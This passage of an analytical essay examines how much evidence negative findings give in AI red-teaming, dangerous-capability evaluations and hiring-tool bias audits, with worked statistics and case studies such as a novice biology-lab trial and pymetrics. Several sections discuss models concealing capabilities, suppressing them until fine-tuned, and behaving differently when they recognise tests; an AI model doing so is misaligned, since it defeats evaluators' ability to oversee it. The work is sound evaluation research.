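Skilled elicitation can escape the limit, because the theorems assume that each prompt has only a small chance of drawing out the harm. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then favours "acceptable" by 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would favour "acceptable" by only 1.5 to 1. These percentages are invented, and real ones would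 have to be measured. But they show that a high attack success rate is not enough, because the campaign must succeed much more often against dangerous models than against acceptable ones.

### Related prompts and repeated samples

The whole campaign also counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages. The expert adjusts each message to the reply before it, so the messages are not independent attempts. For a second trial, someone has to start from scratch, preferably a different person.

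Ordinary benchmarks have a milder version of the same problem. Their designers often write a limited number of harmful requests and then produce many paraphrases of each. A model that refuses one paraphrase will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. ρ is 0 if the outcomes of related prompts are no more alike than those of unrelated prompts, and 1 if all prompts in a family always have the same outcome. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If families have 25 members and ρ is only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The effective sample size then falls from 520 to about 153, and the upper bound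 after a clean run rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%. The 1.9% is approximate because the design effect corrects a variance and was not designed for zero counts. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which represents the correlation directly.

Measured correlations can be far higher than 0.1. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, the correlation within a prompt was 0.258 with 20 observations per prompt, so 2,400 observations gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule averaged 0.896. The design effect was about 40, so several thousand questions gave only as much information as roughly 130 independent ones. After correction for this, the benchmark no longer showed which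 of three leading models was best.

*CuRSE-Bench* (2026), which tests the safety of image generators across cultures, derives its 10,709 culture-specific prompts from 1,452 underlying harms. If an image generator passed every prompt, the rule of three would suggest an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate. In the worst case, though, the generator would always respond the same way to paraphrases of one harm, so the test would amount to only 1,452 trials and the bound would be 0.2%. Clustering doesn't always change the conclusion. *CuRSE-Bench* also reported a positive finding, a gap in scores that appeared on the culture-specific prompts but not on the control prompts. Averaging within clusters of related prompts reduced the gap on the culture-specific prompts only from 0.82 to 0.80 and left the gap on the controls near zero.

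Benchmarks don't always identify which prompts are related. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) infers families of related prompts from similarity of meaning, and finds that treating all prompts as independent consistently overstates the effective sample size.

Sampling the same prompt many times helps even less than paraphrasing it. As the number of repeats grows, the effective number of observations from one item approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between repeats. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured this for models that grade answers and found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

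Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows how repeated sampling can make a reported result unclear. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Kaur therefore proposes a reporting template in which developers state what they counted as a trial.

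Related prompts can help an analyst compare two models. If both models answer the same prompts, a hard prompt is hard for both, and the analyst can compare them prompt by prompt. *Who Gets Named* notes that applying the usual design effect to such a comparison would correct in the wrong direction.

### Testing a claim that a capability is below a threshold

A developer who says that a capability is absent usually means that it is too rare to matter. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) turns this claim into a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester chooses a threshold rate p₀ and starts by assuming that the model's true success rate is at least p₀. The tester concludes that the rate is lower only if the model succeeds so few times that such a result would be unlikely at a rate of p₀.

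With a threshold of 1% and a 5% limit on false certification, no successes in 299 trials is enough to certify a model, as is one in 473 or two in 628. Allowing a few successes over more trials makes a safe model less likely to fail. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has only a 74% chance of no successes in 299 trials, but a 92% chance of at most one in 473. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that a model's true rate is above the threshold.

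Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data. They found that several widely cited negative findings came from too few trials to support the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied.

The paper also describes a sequential test, which can stop early. After every trial, the tester updates the likelihood ratio between two rates and stops when it reaches either of two limits fixed in advance. To distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with at most a 5% chance of error in each direction, the limits are about 19 to 1 either way. A run of 585 trials without a success reaches the limit for the lower rate, and each success along the way adds about 138 trials to the number needed. A conventional test with the same error limits would need roughly 3,100 trials. Few runs have no successes, and the paper puts the average saving at up to 40% when the capability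 is truly absent.

Stopping early is safe only if the stopping rule allows for it. Suppose a developer runs the ordinary 299-trial test, and after every failure makes a change that doesn't lower the harm rate and starts the count again. A model with a harm rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, and a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

Testing many capabilities raises a similar difficulty. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities and the test for each has a 5% chance of missing it, the developer has a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use standard corrections for this. In the simplest, Bonferroni's, the tester divides the 5% by the number of capabilities. Colombi and colleagues give the corresponding version of the rule of three, in which the bound for M categories is ln(M/0.05)/n. For ten categories and 520 trials of each,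 the bound rises from 0.58% to about 1.0%.

The developer doesn't need the correction if it will release the model only when all ten tests find no harm. A model with a dangerous capability would then be released only if the test for that capability missed it, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The correction is needed when some categories show harm and the developer wants to say that the rest are safe. It then has to count all ten categories, not just those that showed no harm, because the developer picked those after seeing the results.

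All this assumes a known list of categories. Colombi and colleagues prove that when the list is open-ended, no useful bound can depend on the number of trials alone. Testers have to use the pattern of what they observed and assume something about how the rates of the remaining categories decline. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, studies the related problem of certifying performance across a family of environments from a sample of tests. The number of tests required depends on how much the environments differ.

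### The same arithmetic in a bias audit

Bias audits nearly always find some gap between groups, so a negative finding is usually that the gap was not statistically significant, rather than a count of zero. Small samples make that result easy to get.

Suppose 40 men and 40 women apply for a job, and a hiring tool advances 20 of the men (50%) and 15 of the women (37.5%). The impact ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. To test for significance, the auditor divides the gap of 12.5 percentage points by its standard error, the typical amount by which chance alone would move it. Overall the tool advanced 35 of 80 people, or 43.75%, so

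standard error = √(0.4375 × 0.5625 × (1/40 + 1/40)) = 0.111

z = 0.125 / 0.111 = 1.13

z is below the conventional threshold of 1.96, so the auditor reports no significant disparity. But power, the probability that a test will detect a disparity of a given size, is only about 20% here. If the tool advanced 50% of men and 37.5% of women in the long run, about four in five audits of this size would still find no significant disparity.

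A non-significant result has a 95% probability if the tool treats both groups alike and about an 80% probability if the true gap is 12.5 points, so the likelihood ratio favours equal treatment by only 1.2 to 1. But the observed gap of 12.5 points is about 1.9 times as probable if the true gap is that size as it is if there is no gap. By reporting only "no significant disparity", the auditor makes weak evidence of a disparity look like a clearance.

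With 400 men and 400 women and the same selection rates, z is 3.6 and the result is clearly significant. Power is now about 95%, so an audit of this size would be roughly 18 times as likely to find no significant gap if the tool treated men and women equally as it would if the true gap were 12.5 points. The 95% interval for the impact ratio runs from 0.64 to 0.88, so the auditor can say that the tool favours men, but not that its long-run impact ratio is below 0.8.

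Small samples also produce false alarms. If the tool advances half of each group in the long run, an audit of 40 men and 40 women will still produce an impact ratio below 0.8 about 30% of the time. With 400 in each group, this almost never happens. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticises audits for comparing a single estimate with a fixed threshold, and points out that the error is worst for small intersectional groups, such as women of one ethnicity.

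*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) advises auditors to work out the necessary group sizes beforehand, and notes that earlier guidance neglected groups of unequal size. The size of the smaller group matters most for power. In the example, increasing the number of men from 40 to 400 while keeping 40 women raises power from 20% to only 32%, and even an unlimited number of men would raise it only to 35%. An auditor would need about 250 people in each group to reach the usual target of 80%.

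Statistical power is also a problem when developers claim that a new model is safer than the last. Kaur calculates that evaluators need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful outputs from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. It is much easier to show that one model's harm rate is below 1% than to show that the rate has halved from one model to the next.

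### Equivalence tests

More data make a negative finding more informative, but an ordinary significance test still can't prove that a tool is fair enough. An auditor who wants to prove that needs an equivalence test, which starts from Cen and Alur's presumption of noncompliance.

The auditor first fixes a margin, the largest acceptable disparity. Under the four-fifths rule, a natural choice is a ratio of women's to men's selection rates between 0.8 and 1.25. The upper limit is 1/0.8, so that the rule treats both sexes alike. The auditor then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a ratio of 0.8 or less and one to rule out a ratio of 1.25 or more. The tool passes only if both tests succeed. With a 5% error limit on each, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the ratio lies inside the margin.

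Suppose the tool advances half of the 40 men and half of the 40 women. The observed ratio is 1, but the 90% interval runs from 0.69 to 1.44, so the tool doesn't pass. With 400 people in each group and the same rates, the interval runs from 0.89 to 1.12, so the tool passes.

Even a fair tool therefore needs a lot of data to pass. If the true selection rate is 50% for both groups, an auditor needs about 345 people in each group to have an 80% chance of certifying the tool. If the tool selects only 5% of applicants, the auditor needs around 6,500 in each group. Many employers will never have that many applicants, and their audits often can neither find a disparity nor rule one out. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) accordingly treats certifying a system and flagging it as separate tasks.

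The same method works for claims about capabilities. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines claims that compressing a model, which makes it cheaper to run, doesn't reduce its performance. It calculates how many questions an equivalence test would need with a margin of two percentage points. If the original evaluation used fewer, the paper labels the claim "underpowered for its own assertion". The compressed model may well be as good as the original, but the evaluation was too small to show it.

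An equivalence test is easiest to abuse through the choice of margin. Almost any system will pass if the margin is wide enough, and an auditor who has already seen the confidence interval can always choose a margin that contains it. Statistics cannot determine the right margin, because that depends on how much disparity or danger people are prepared to accept.

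## Checking whether the test could have found the problem

Sample-size calculations assume that a system with the problem would show it at least sometimes during the test. If it never would, more trials won't reveal the problem. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines giving a dog a written intelligence test that works well on humans. Dogs clearly have some intelligence, but the dog scores zero, at least partly because it can't read. Ten thousand more questions would put a tighter limit on the dog's expected score without telling us any more about its intelligence.

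A set of harmful prompts can miss a problem in the same way, because the harm may come mostly from requests that the test almost never includes. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On one measure of textual similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other but only about 0.06 against the real queries. These were ordinary queries, though, and real attacks may look much more like the benchmarks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that would settle the question.

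Suppose there is a 20% chance that a test can't detect the capability it is looking for, so that a dangerous model would pass every trial. A dangerous model then has at least a 20% chance of producing a negative finding, however many trials the evaluators run. The likelihood ratio in favour of "harmless" therefore can't exceed 1/0.2, or 5 to 1, and someone who started with even odds can't become more than 83% confident that the model is harmless. Only evidence that the test works can raise that limit.

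### The assumptions behind a capability evaluation

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what must be true before a negative finding can support a claim that a model is safe. The evaluators must have thought of the relevant threats, any dangerous model must be able to pass their proxy tasks, and their elicitation must have been strong enough. A claim that the developer's next model will be safe also requires warning signs to appear before the danger does.

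Consulting specialists in weapons or hacking gives some support to the claim that evaluators know the threats, provided that attackers couldn't think of anything the specialists missed. Evaluators could check this by asking several groups of experts to list threats separately. If each new group adds threats, the list is incomplete. If new groups stop adding any, the list is more likely to be complete, though people with the same training may overlook the same things. The assumption that specialists can think of everything an attacker could is weakest for well-funded state attackers, whose abilities are classified, and for AI systems acting by themselves. Barnett and Thiergart suggest, for example, that a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that people miss.

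A proxy task can prove safety only if any model that fails it would also fail the real task, whereas proving danger requires that success on the proxy be enough for success on the real task. A model that fails to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack might still get into a company by an easier route, such as an employee who gives away a password. Evaluators could check a proxy by giving it to people who can already do the real task. If many of them fail, a model's failure is weak evidence that it can't do the real task. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could justify their proxies for misuse if they understood the threats as well as attackers do. They don't see how to justify proxies for an autonomous system, which might reach the same end in a way no human would.

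To rule out misuse, evaluators have to elicit more from the model than any attacker could. Developers can help by giving evaluators a version without safety training and letting them fine-tune it, while the public gets only a monitored service. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the developer publishes them. Good evidence would include a list of the methods the evaluators tried and how the score changed as they put in more effort. If the score was still rising when the money ran out, that suggests they stopped too early.

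Even competent evaluators can fail to elicit all of a model's abilities. For example, new scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one hacking test from 5% to 71%. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails every part of a task may learn what it lacks from instructions and examples it is given during use. For an autonomous system, evaluators would have to elicit performance close to the limit of what it can do. Fine-tuning can help only where humans have examples to train the model on, so evaluators can't rely on it to bring out abilities that humans don't have.

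The assumption about warning signs concerns future models. Developers look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop or add protections when they see them. This order is plausible in some cases. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But both capabilities could appear between two tests if evaluators test each time training compute doubles and the dangerous capability needs only 50% more compute than its precursor. They could also appear together because the same underlying improvement causes both, or a breakthrough in training or elicitation could produce a sudden jump. A good record of past forecasts would be evidence against these possibilities, but nobody has one yet, and there may not be many generations of models left in which to build it.

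Barnett and Thiergart argue that if developers can't justify their assumptions, nobody should infer anything about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. This seems too strict, because a doubtful assumption weakens a negative finding without making it worthless. If each of the three assumptions about a present model has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If a dangerous model would always go unnoticed when any of them is false, the likelihood ratio of a negative finding can be at most 3.7 to 1.

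That is still some evidence of safety, but not enough when a mistake would be very harmful. Kaur calculates that a regulator who starts with even odds, and considers a mistaken release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, needs a ratio of 100 to 1. The 90% figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to defend. But a developer who relies on a ratio of 100 to 1 implicitly claims that the chance of a blind test is no more than 1%, and should be able to explain why.

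### Positive controls

The most direct way to check a test's sensitivity is to run it on a positive control, a system already known to have the problem. A bias auditor could take a copy of a hiring tool, lower every woman's score by a fixed amount, and check that the audit detects the bias. Capability evaluators could use a model known to be able to do the dangerous task. If the test misses the problem in the control, a negative finding about any other system is almost no evidence that the problem is absent.

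Finding the problem in the control isn't enough by itself. A skilled red team might be able to coax something objectionable out of almost any model, including one that is acceptable overall. If it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones, it fails against 10% of each. Its failure against a new model is then equally probable either way, so it carries no evidence. The table shows how much a failure is worth at the illustrative rates that Kaur uses:

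| Success against dangerous models | Success against acceptable models | Failed campaigns | Ratio in favour of "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 1 to 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 to 1 |

A developer who reports only that its red team succeeds 90% of the time could be describing any of these rows. Five failed campaigns at rates of 90% and 85% are weaker evidence than one failed campaign at rates of 90% and 10%.

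According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. The number of runs on the control also matters. If a procedure finds the capability in all ten runs, its long-run success rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would miss a dangerous model 26% of the time, and one run that didn't find the capability would favour "acceptable" by at most 3.9 to 1. The success rate on acceptable models is harder to measure, because someone must first establish that those models are acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for that rate, which gives a cautious value for the ratio.

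A control can also be too easy. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes experiments by other researchers, who trained models to suppress a capability and then tried to recover it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often worked. Prompting also worked on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered one model's capability on a code-writing task. Evaluators who relied on prompts would have wrongly certified that this model lacked the capability, even if their prompts had worked perfectly on an ordinary control. Bengio and colleagues also report that models can increasingly recognise tests. Models may perform differently when they do, so a success rate measured on a control may be too optimistic.

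### What the evaluator can't distinguish

Mahran's main argument concerns the evaluator, who can respond only to differences they can perceive when grading answers. Mahran describes each model or evaluator by a partition, which sorts all possible inputs into groups that the model or evaluator can't tell apart internally. Mahran then asks what an evaluator with one partition can establish about a model with another.

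In his worked example, a judge marks solutions to a problem but reads only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. The reasoning behind each answer may be valid or flawed, so there are twenty possible solutions, but the judge can distinguish only ten kinds. The judge sends the model a solution and accepts any reply that looks to him the same as the one he sent. A model that misreads 8 as 3 has to give the same reply to solutions ending in either digit, so it fails on at least one of them. The judge has then proved that the model misses a distinction he can draw.

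Suppose two models both pass. One reads only the final digit, and the other also reads the reasoning. Both always reply with the right digit and a valid argument, so the judge can't tell them apart. In Mahran's terms, a judge can certify a difference but not a sameness, because a pass proves that a model distinguishes at least as much as he does, but not that it distinguishes no more.

Testing the model harder doesn't help, because the judge limits what the test can detect. Adding a second judge who reads the reasoning helps to some extent, because a model that can follow the reasoning can then prove it by returning flawed arguments when given flawed ones. But if it keeps returning valid arguments, it fails in exactly the same way as a model that can't follow the reasoning. More generally, a model with an ability could in principle behave just like one without it. A safety case that relies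 only on a model's behaviour to show that it lacks an ability must therefore assume that the model is cooperating.

This proves that concealment is possible, but it gives no probability that any actual model conceals anything. To imitate a weaker model exactly, a model would have to know how the weaker one behaves and be able to reproduce it. The theory also assumes that models distinguish inputs exactly, while real models do so noisily. And a model that can distinguish inputs isn't necessarily competent, since a program that only copies its input passes the judge's test. A negative finding is therefore still some evidence of absence if there is good reason to think concealment unlikely. Evidence outside the model's control, such as a log it can't write to, could provide such a reason.

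The judge's limits matter even when nothing is concealed. Mahran notes that a pass alone doesn't show whether the evaluator could perceive enough for the task. For example, if a bias auditor's records list only sex and ethnicity, the auditor can't detect that a tool rejects disabled people more often, however many applicants the records cover.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most careful negative findings about AI and biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and language models (77). Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model the process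 of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not significant. The risk ratio (the completion rate with models divided by the rate without them) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The abstract's conclusion that they "did not substantially increase" completion is stronger than the evidence on this outcome supports.

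The researchers had planned for many more completions, assuming rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them. The actual rate without models was about half the forecast and a third of the rate the researchers had assumed.

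At that rate, Hong and colleagues estimate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Since the internet group had five completions, the model group would have needed 13 for a significant result. It had four. That split of the nine completions is about 2.4 times as probable if the models made no difference as if they doubled the odds, which is weak evidence against a doubling. It is about 6 times as probable if the models made no difference as if they tripled the odds.

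The other outcomes suggest some benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner on average. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance. It still makes a very large average effect, such as a tenfold increase, look unlikely for these models and users.

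The trial met some of the assumptions about elicitation and proxies better than others. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, and everyone had four hours of training in using them. But 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture. The trial was also probably easier than the real process, because the laboratory was already equipped and participants didn't have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

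The trial also had no positive control. A third group with an expert tutor would have shown whether any form of help could get novices through the sequence in eight weeks. If tutored novices had also mostly failed, the low completion rate with language models would be weak evidence about how much the models can help. The cell culture results partly make up for this, because they show that the trial could detect an advantage on an easier task.

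Computer-based tests gave very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. These results may overstate how much a model helps someone at a laboratory bench, though more skilled users might achieve more than the laboratory trial suggests.

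Novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, could plausibly explain the gap. Models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, as Hong and colleagues noticed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the participants' transcripts in November 2026 and found frequent incorrect advice. They show a 2026 model giving correct advice where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method. If bad advice was a major barrier, the trial's result may be weak evidence about newer models. But better advice in a transcript doesn't prove that novices could carry it out, and nobody appears to have repeated the randomised trial with 2026 models.

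### How long a negative finding stays valid

The available models changed while Hong and colleagues were running their trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, in the last weeks of the study. The paper came out in February 2026, about six months after the final session, and by then the models behind its main result were no longer the newest. A slow, realistic test gives better evidence than a quick benchmark about the models it covers, but it covers fewer of the models people are using when they read the results.

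A negative finding can also become outdated even if the model hasn't changed. Someone may find a better prompt, write better scaffolding or let the model use more computing power before it answers, and users may improve with practice. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including extra computing power at the time of use. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly run some biological design workflows themselves. A trial in which novices had to follow a chatbot's instructions wouldn't cover an agent that does part of the work for them. A positive finding doesn't become outdated in this way, because the model has already shown the capability.

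How long a negative finding remains valid depends on how soon something changes that could affect the result, such as the model, its tools, the computing power available or the skill of its likely users. A change in any of these can make a retest necessary within weeks. If none of them has changed much, the finding may hold for longer, although evaluators can't always know what tools attackers have built.

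The consequences also depend on how the developer released the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can retest it when a new technique appears and restrict access if the result is worse. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies. A negative finding can therefore justify publishing the weights only if it accounts for every tool and method that people might apply to the model while copies exist, including those invented after the tests.

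## Judging a bias audit that clears a hiring tool

An audit that clears a hiring tool can fail for the same reasons as an evaluation that finds no dangerous capability. The best-documented case is pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by how they played online games. Outside auditors largely confirmed its claims about fairness, and the company's own researchers found no worrying differences between racial groups. In 2026 another team analysed about 4.2 million applications and found adverse impact against Black applicants in more than one in ten of the jobs it could test.

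### The audit that pymetrics passed

To build a model for a job, pymetrics had 50 to 100 of the employer's best current employees play its games, and trained the model to recognise applicants who played like them. Pymetrics then tested the model on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their sex and race. A model passed if it satisfied the four-fifths rule. If the company couldn't build a model that passed, it didn't release one.

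*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports an audit of this process from the summer of 2020. pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there. The auditors, from Northeastern University, received the money as a grant to the university, in full, before they delivered any findings. They published the contract and budget, kept their tests secret from the company, and reserved the right to publish bad results after giving it 30 days to fix the problems. These precautions make it unlikely that the payment bought a favourable answer, but they didn't stop the two sides from agreeing in advance to leave some questions out of the audit.

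The auditors found that the company's code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and that the models didn't use race or sex as inputs. As a positive control for the company's own check, they also fed the system deliberately distorted training data, and they never got a biased model past the check. The software didn't stop employees from releasing an unchecked model, but a second data scientist had to review each model, along with a checklist of more than 100 questions.

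The last question was whether missing data could distort the check. Some groups of players had more gaps in their data than others, and the company filled the gaps with median values. The auditors tried other ways of handling the gaps on the one model whose data they had, and the model still passed the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. An employer that advanced only the top 10% of applicants couldn't rely on that result.

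Wilson and colleagues are clear about what they didn't examine. They had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They didn't study whether the games measure anything that matters for a job. They saw the working files for seven completed models, but the data for only one. They also didn't audit the company's back-testing, which repeated the fairness check each year on actual applicants.

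The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to those limits. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, their report for the company's clients, stated more strongly that the process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". The audit supports this claim for the company's bias group, but a client could easily have read it as a promise about its own applicants, whom the auditors hadn't studied.

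### Testing each job separately

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could ask them to remove confidential information but couldn't veto their findings. Across all the applications, its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 52.5/58.3 = 0.90, which is above 0.8. This agrees with a 2023 analysis by the company's researchers that also pooled all the jobs.

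The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For Black applicants, 772 positions had enough people of known race to analyse, and 136 of these (17.6%) showed adverse impact.

An invented example with two jobs shows how both results can be true:

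| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 480 of 800 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Job B | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.90 |

The model for Job B recommends Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants, a gap far too large to be due to chance. But four-fifths of the applicants want Job A, where the rates are equal, so the pooled ratio looks acceptable. Disparities in opposite directions can cancel out completely when pooled, as in Bommasani and colleagues' example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

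Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any job. Suppose the model for one job recommends 80% of applicants and the model for another recommends 40%, regardless of race. If 200 of 1,000 Black applicants and 800 of 1,000 white applicants apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the pooled rates are 48% and 72%, and the impact ratio is 0.67. An auditor who looked only at the pooled figures would report adverse impact, even though each model recommends Black and white applicants at the same rate.

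The job is the better unit of analysis because people apply for particular jobs, and fair treatment of applicants for other jobs doesn't help someone a biased model rejects. The US guidelines on hiring also assess adverse impact job by job. Averaging the jobs' ratios doesn't solve the problem. Bommasani and colleagues report an "aggregate impact ratio" of 0.839 for Black applicants, apparently such an average, which would also have cleared the company.

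### Correcting for 772 comparisons

When an audit tests hundreds of jobs, some will look biased by chance. In a comparison of two fixed groups, chance alone would produce a significant gap against Black applicants about 2.5% of the time, or in 19 of 772 positions. Bommasani and colleagues compared each group with whichever group had the highest rate at that position, which makes false alarms more likely. With three other groups to choose from, the false alarm rate could be as high as 7.5%, or 58 positions. The researchers found gaps in 136 positions, so chance can't explain all of them, but it could explain some.

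To deal with this they used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place k with

k × 0.05 / 772

The analyst then finds the largest p-value that is below its own limit, and flags it and every smaller one. The stricter Bonferroni correction would flag only p-values below 0.05/772, or about 0.00006, and so would miss many real disparities.

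After the correction, 82 positions (10.6%) still showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Around four of those might be false alarms, or perhaps a dozen if one allows for the choice of comparison group. The correction made much more difference for some groups than for others:

| Group | Positions analysed | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
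| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The uncorrected figures alone would have made a weak case for Hispanic applicants and a strong one for Black applicants. The corrected figure is the better basis for a claim about the company's models in general. But the correction doesn't clear the 54 positions it removed from the count for Black applicants, because there may be too little evidence about them. An investigator who starts with a complaint about one job has only one comparison to make, so the uncorrected result for that job may be more relevant.

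Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, about 26% of all the applications they submitted. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group at each of these positions, they would have recommended 11,513 more. Black women fared worse, with about 44% of their applications going to positions that had adverse impact against them. The 2020 auditors had agreed not to examine Black women as a group.

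More than 60% of applicants didn't report belonging to any of the four racial groups, so Bommasani and colleagues think they have underestimated the total amount of adverse impact. That seems right for the number of people and positions affected, because they couldn't test positions with too few applicants of known race. But the 10.6% may be too high or too low, because the untested positions may have been better or worse than the rest. Title VII allows job-related procedures even if they have adverse impact, and the researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they can't say whether any employer broke the law.

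### Why the two studies don't contradict each other

The first auditors showed that pymetrics faithfully ran a fairness check before it released a model. Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened when real people applied. A model can pass the check and still fail with real applicants because pymetrics tested it on a proxy for them, a "bias group" drawn from earlier players with each racial group in equal proportion. Black applicants for one employer's finance jobs may play the games differently from Black players in general, and the same may be true of white applicants.

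Wilson and colleagues saw this risk. They said they couldn't directly check whether the bias group resembled future applicants, and they called back-testing a reasonable safeguard. The clearance therefore depended partly on a step outside the audit. The later data don't show whether back-testing missed the disparities, or whether the company found them and then replaced the models.

Even if the auditors had studied real applicants for all seven of the models they saw, they could easily have missed the problem. If 10.6% of models have adverse impact, a random sample of seven has a 46% chance of including none. Finding none in seven would also be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with as many as 35% of models having adverse impact.

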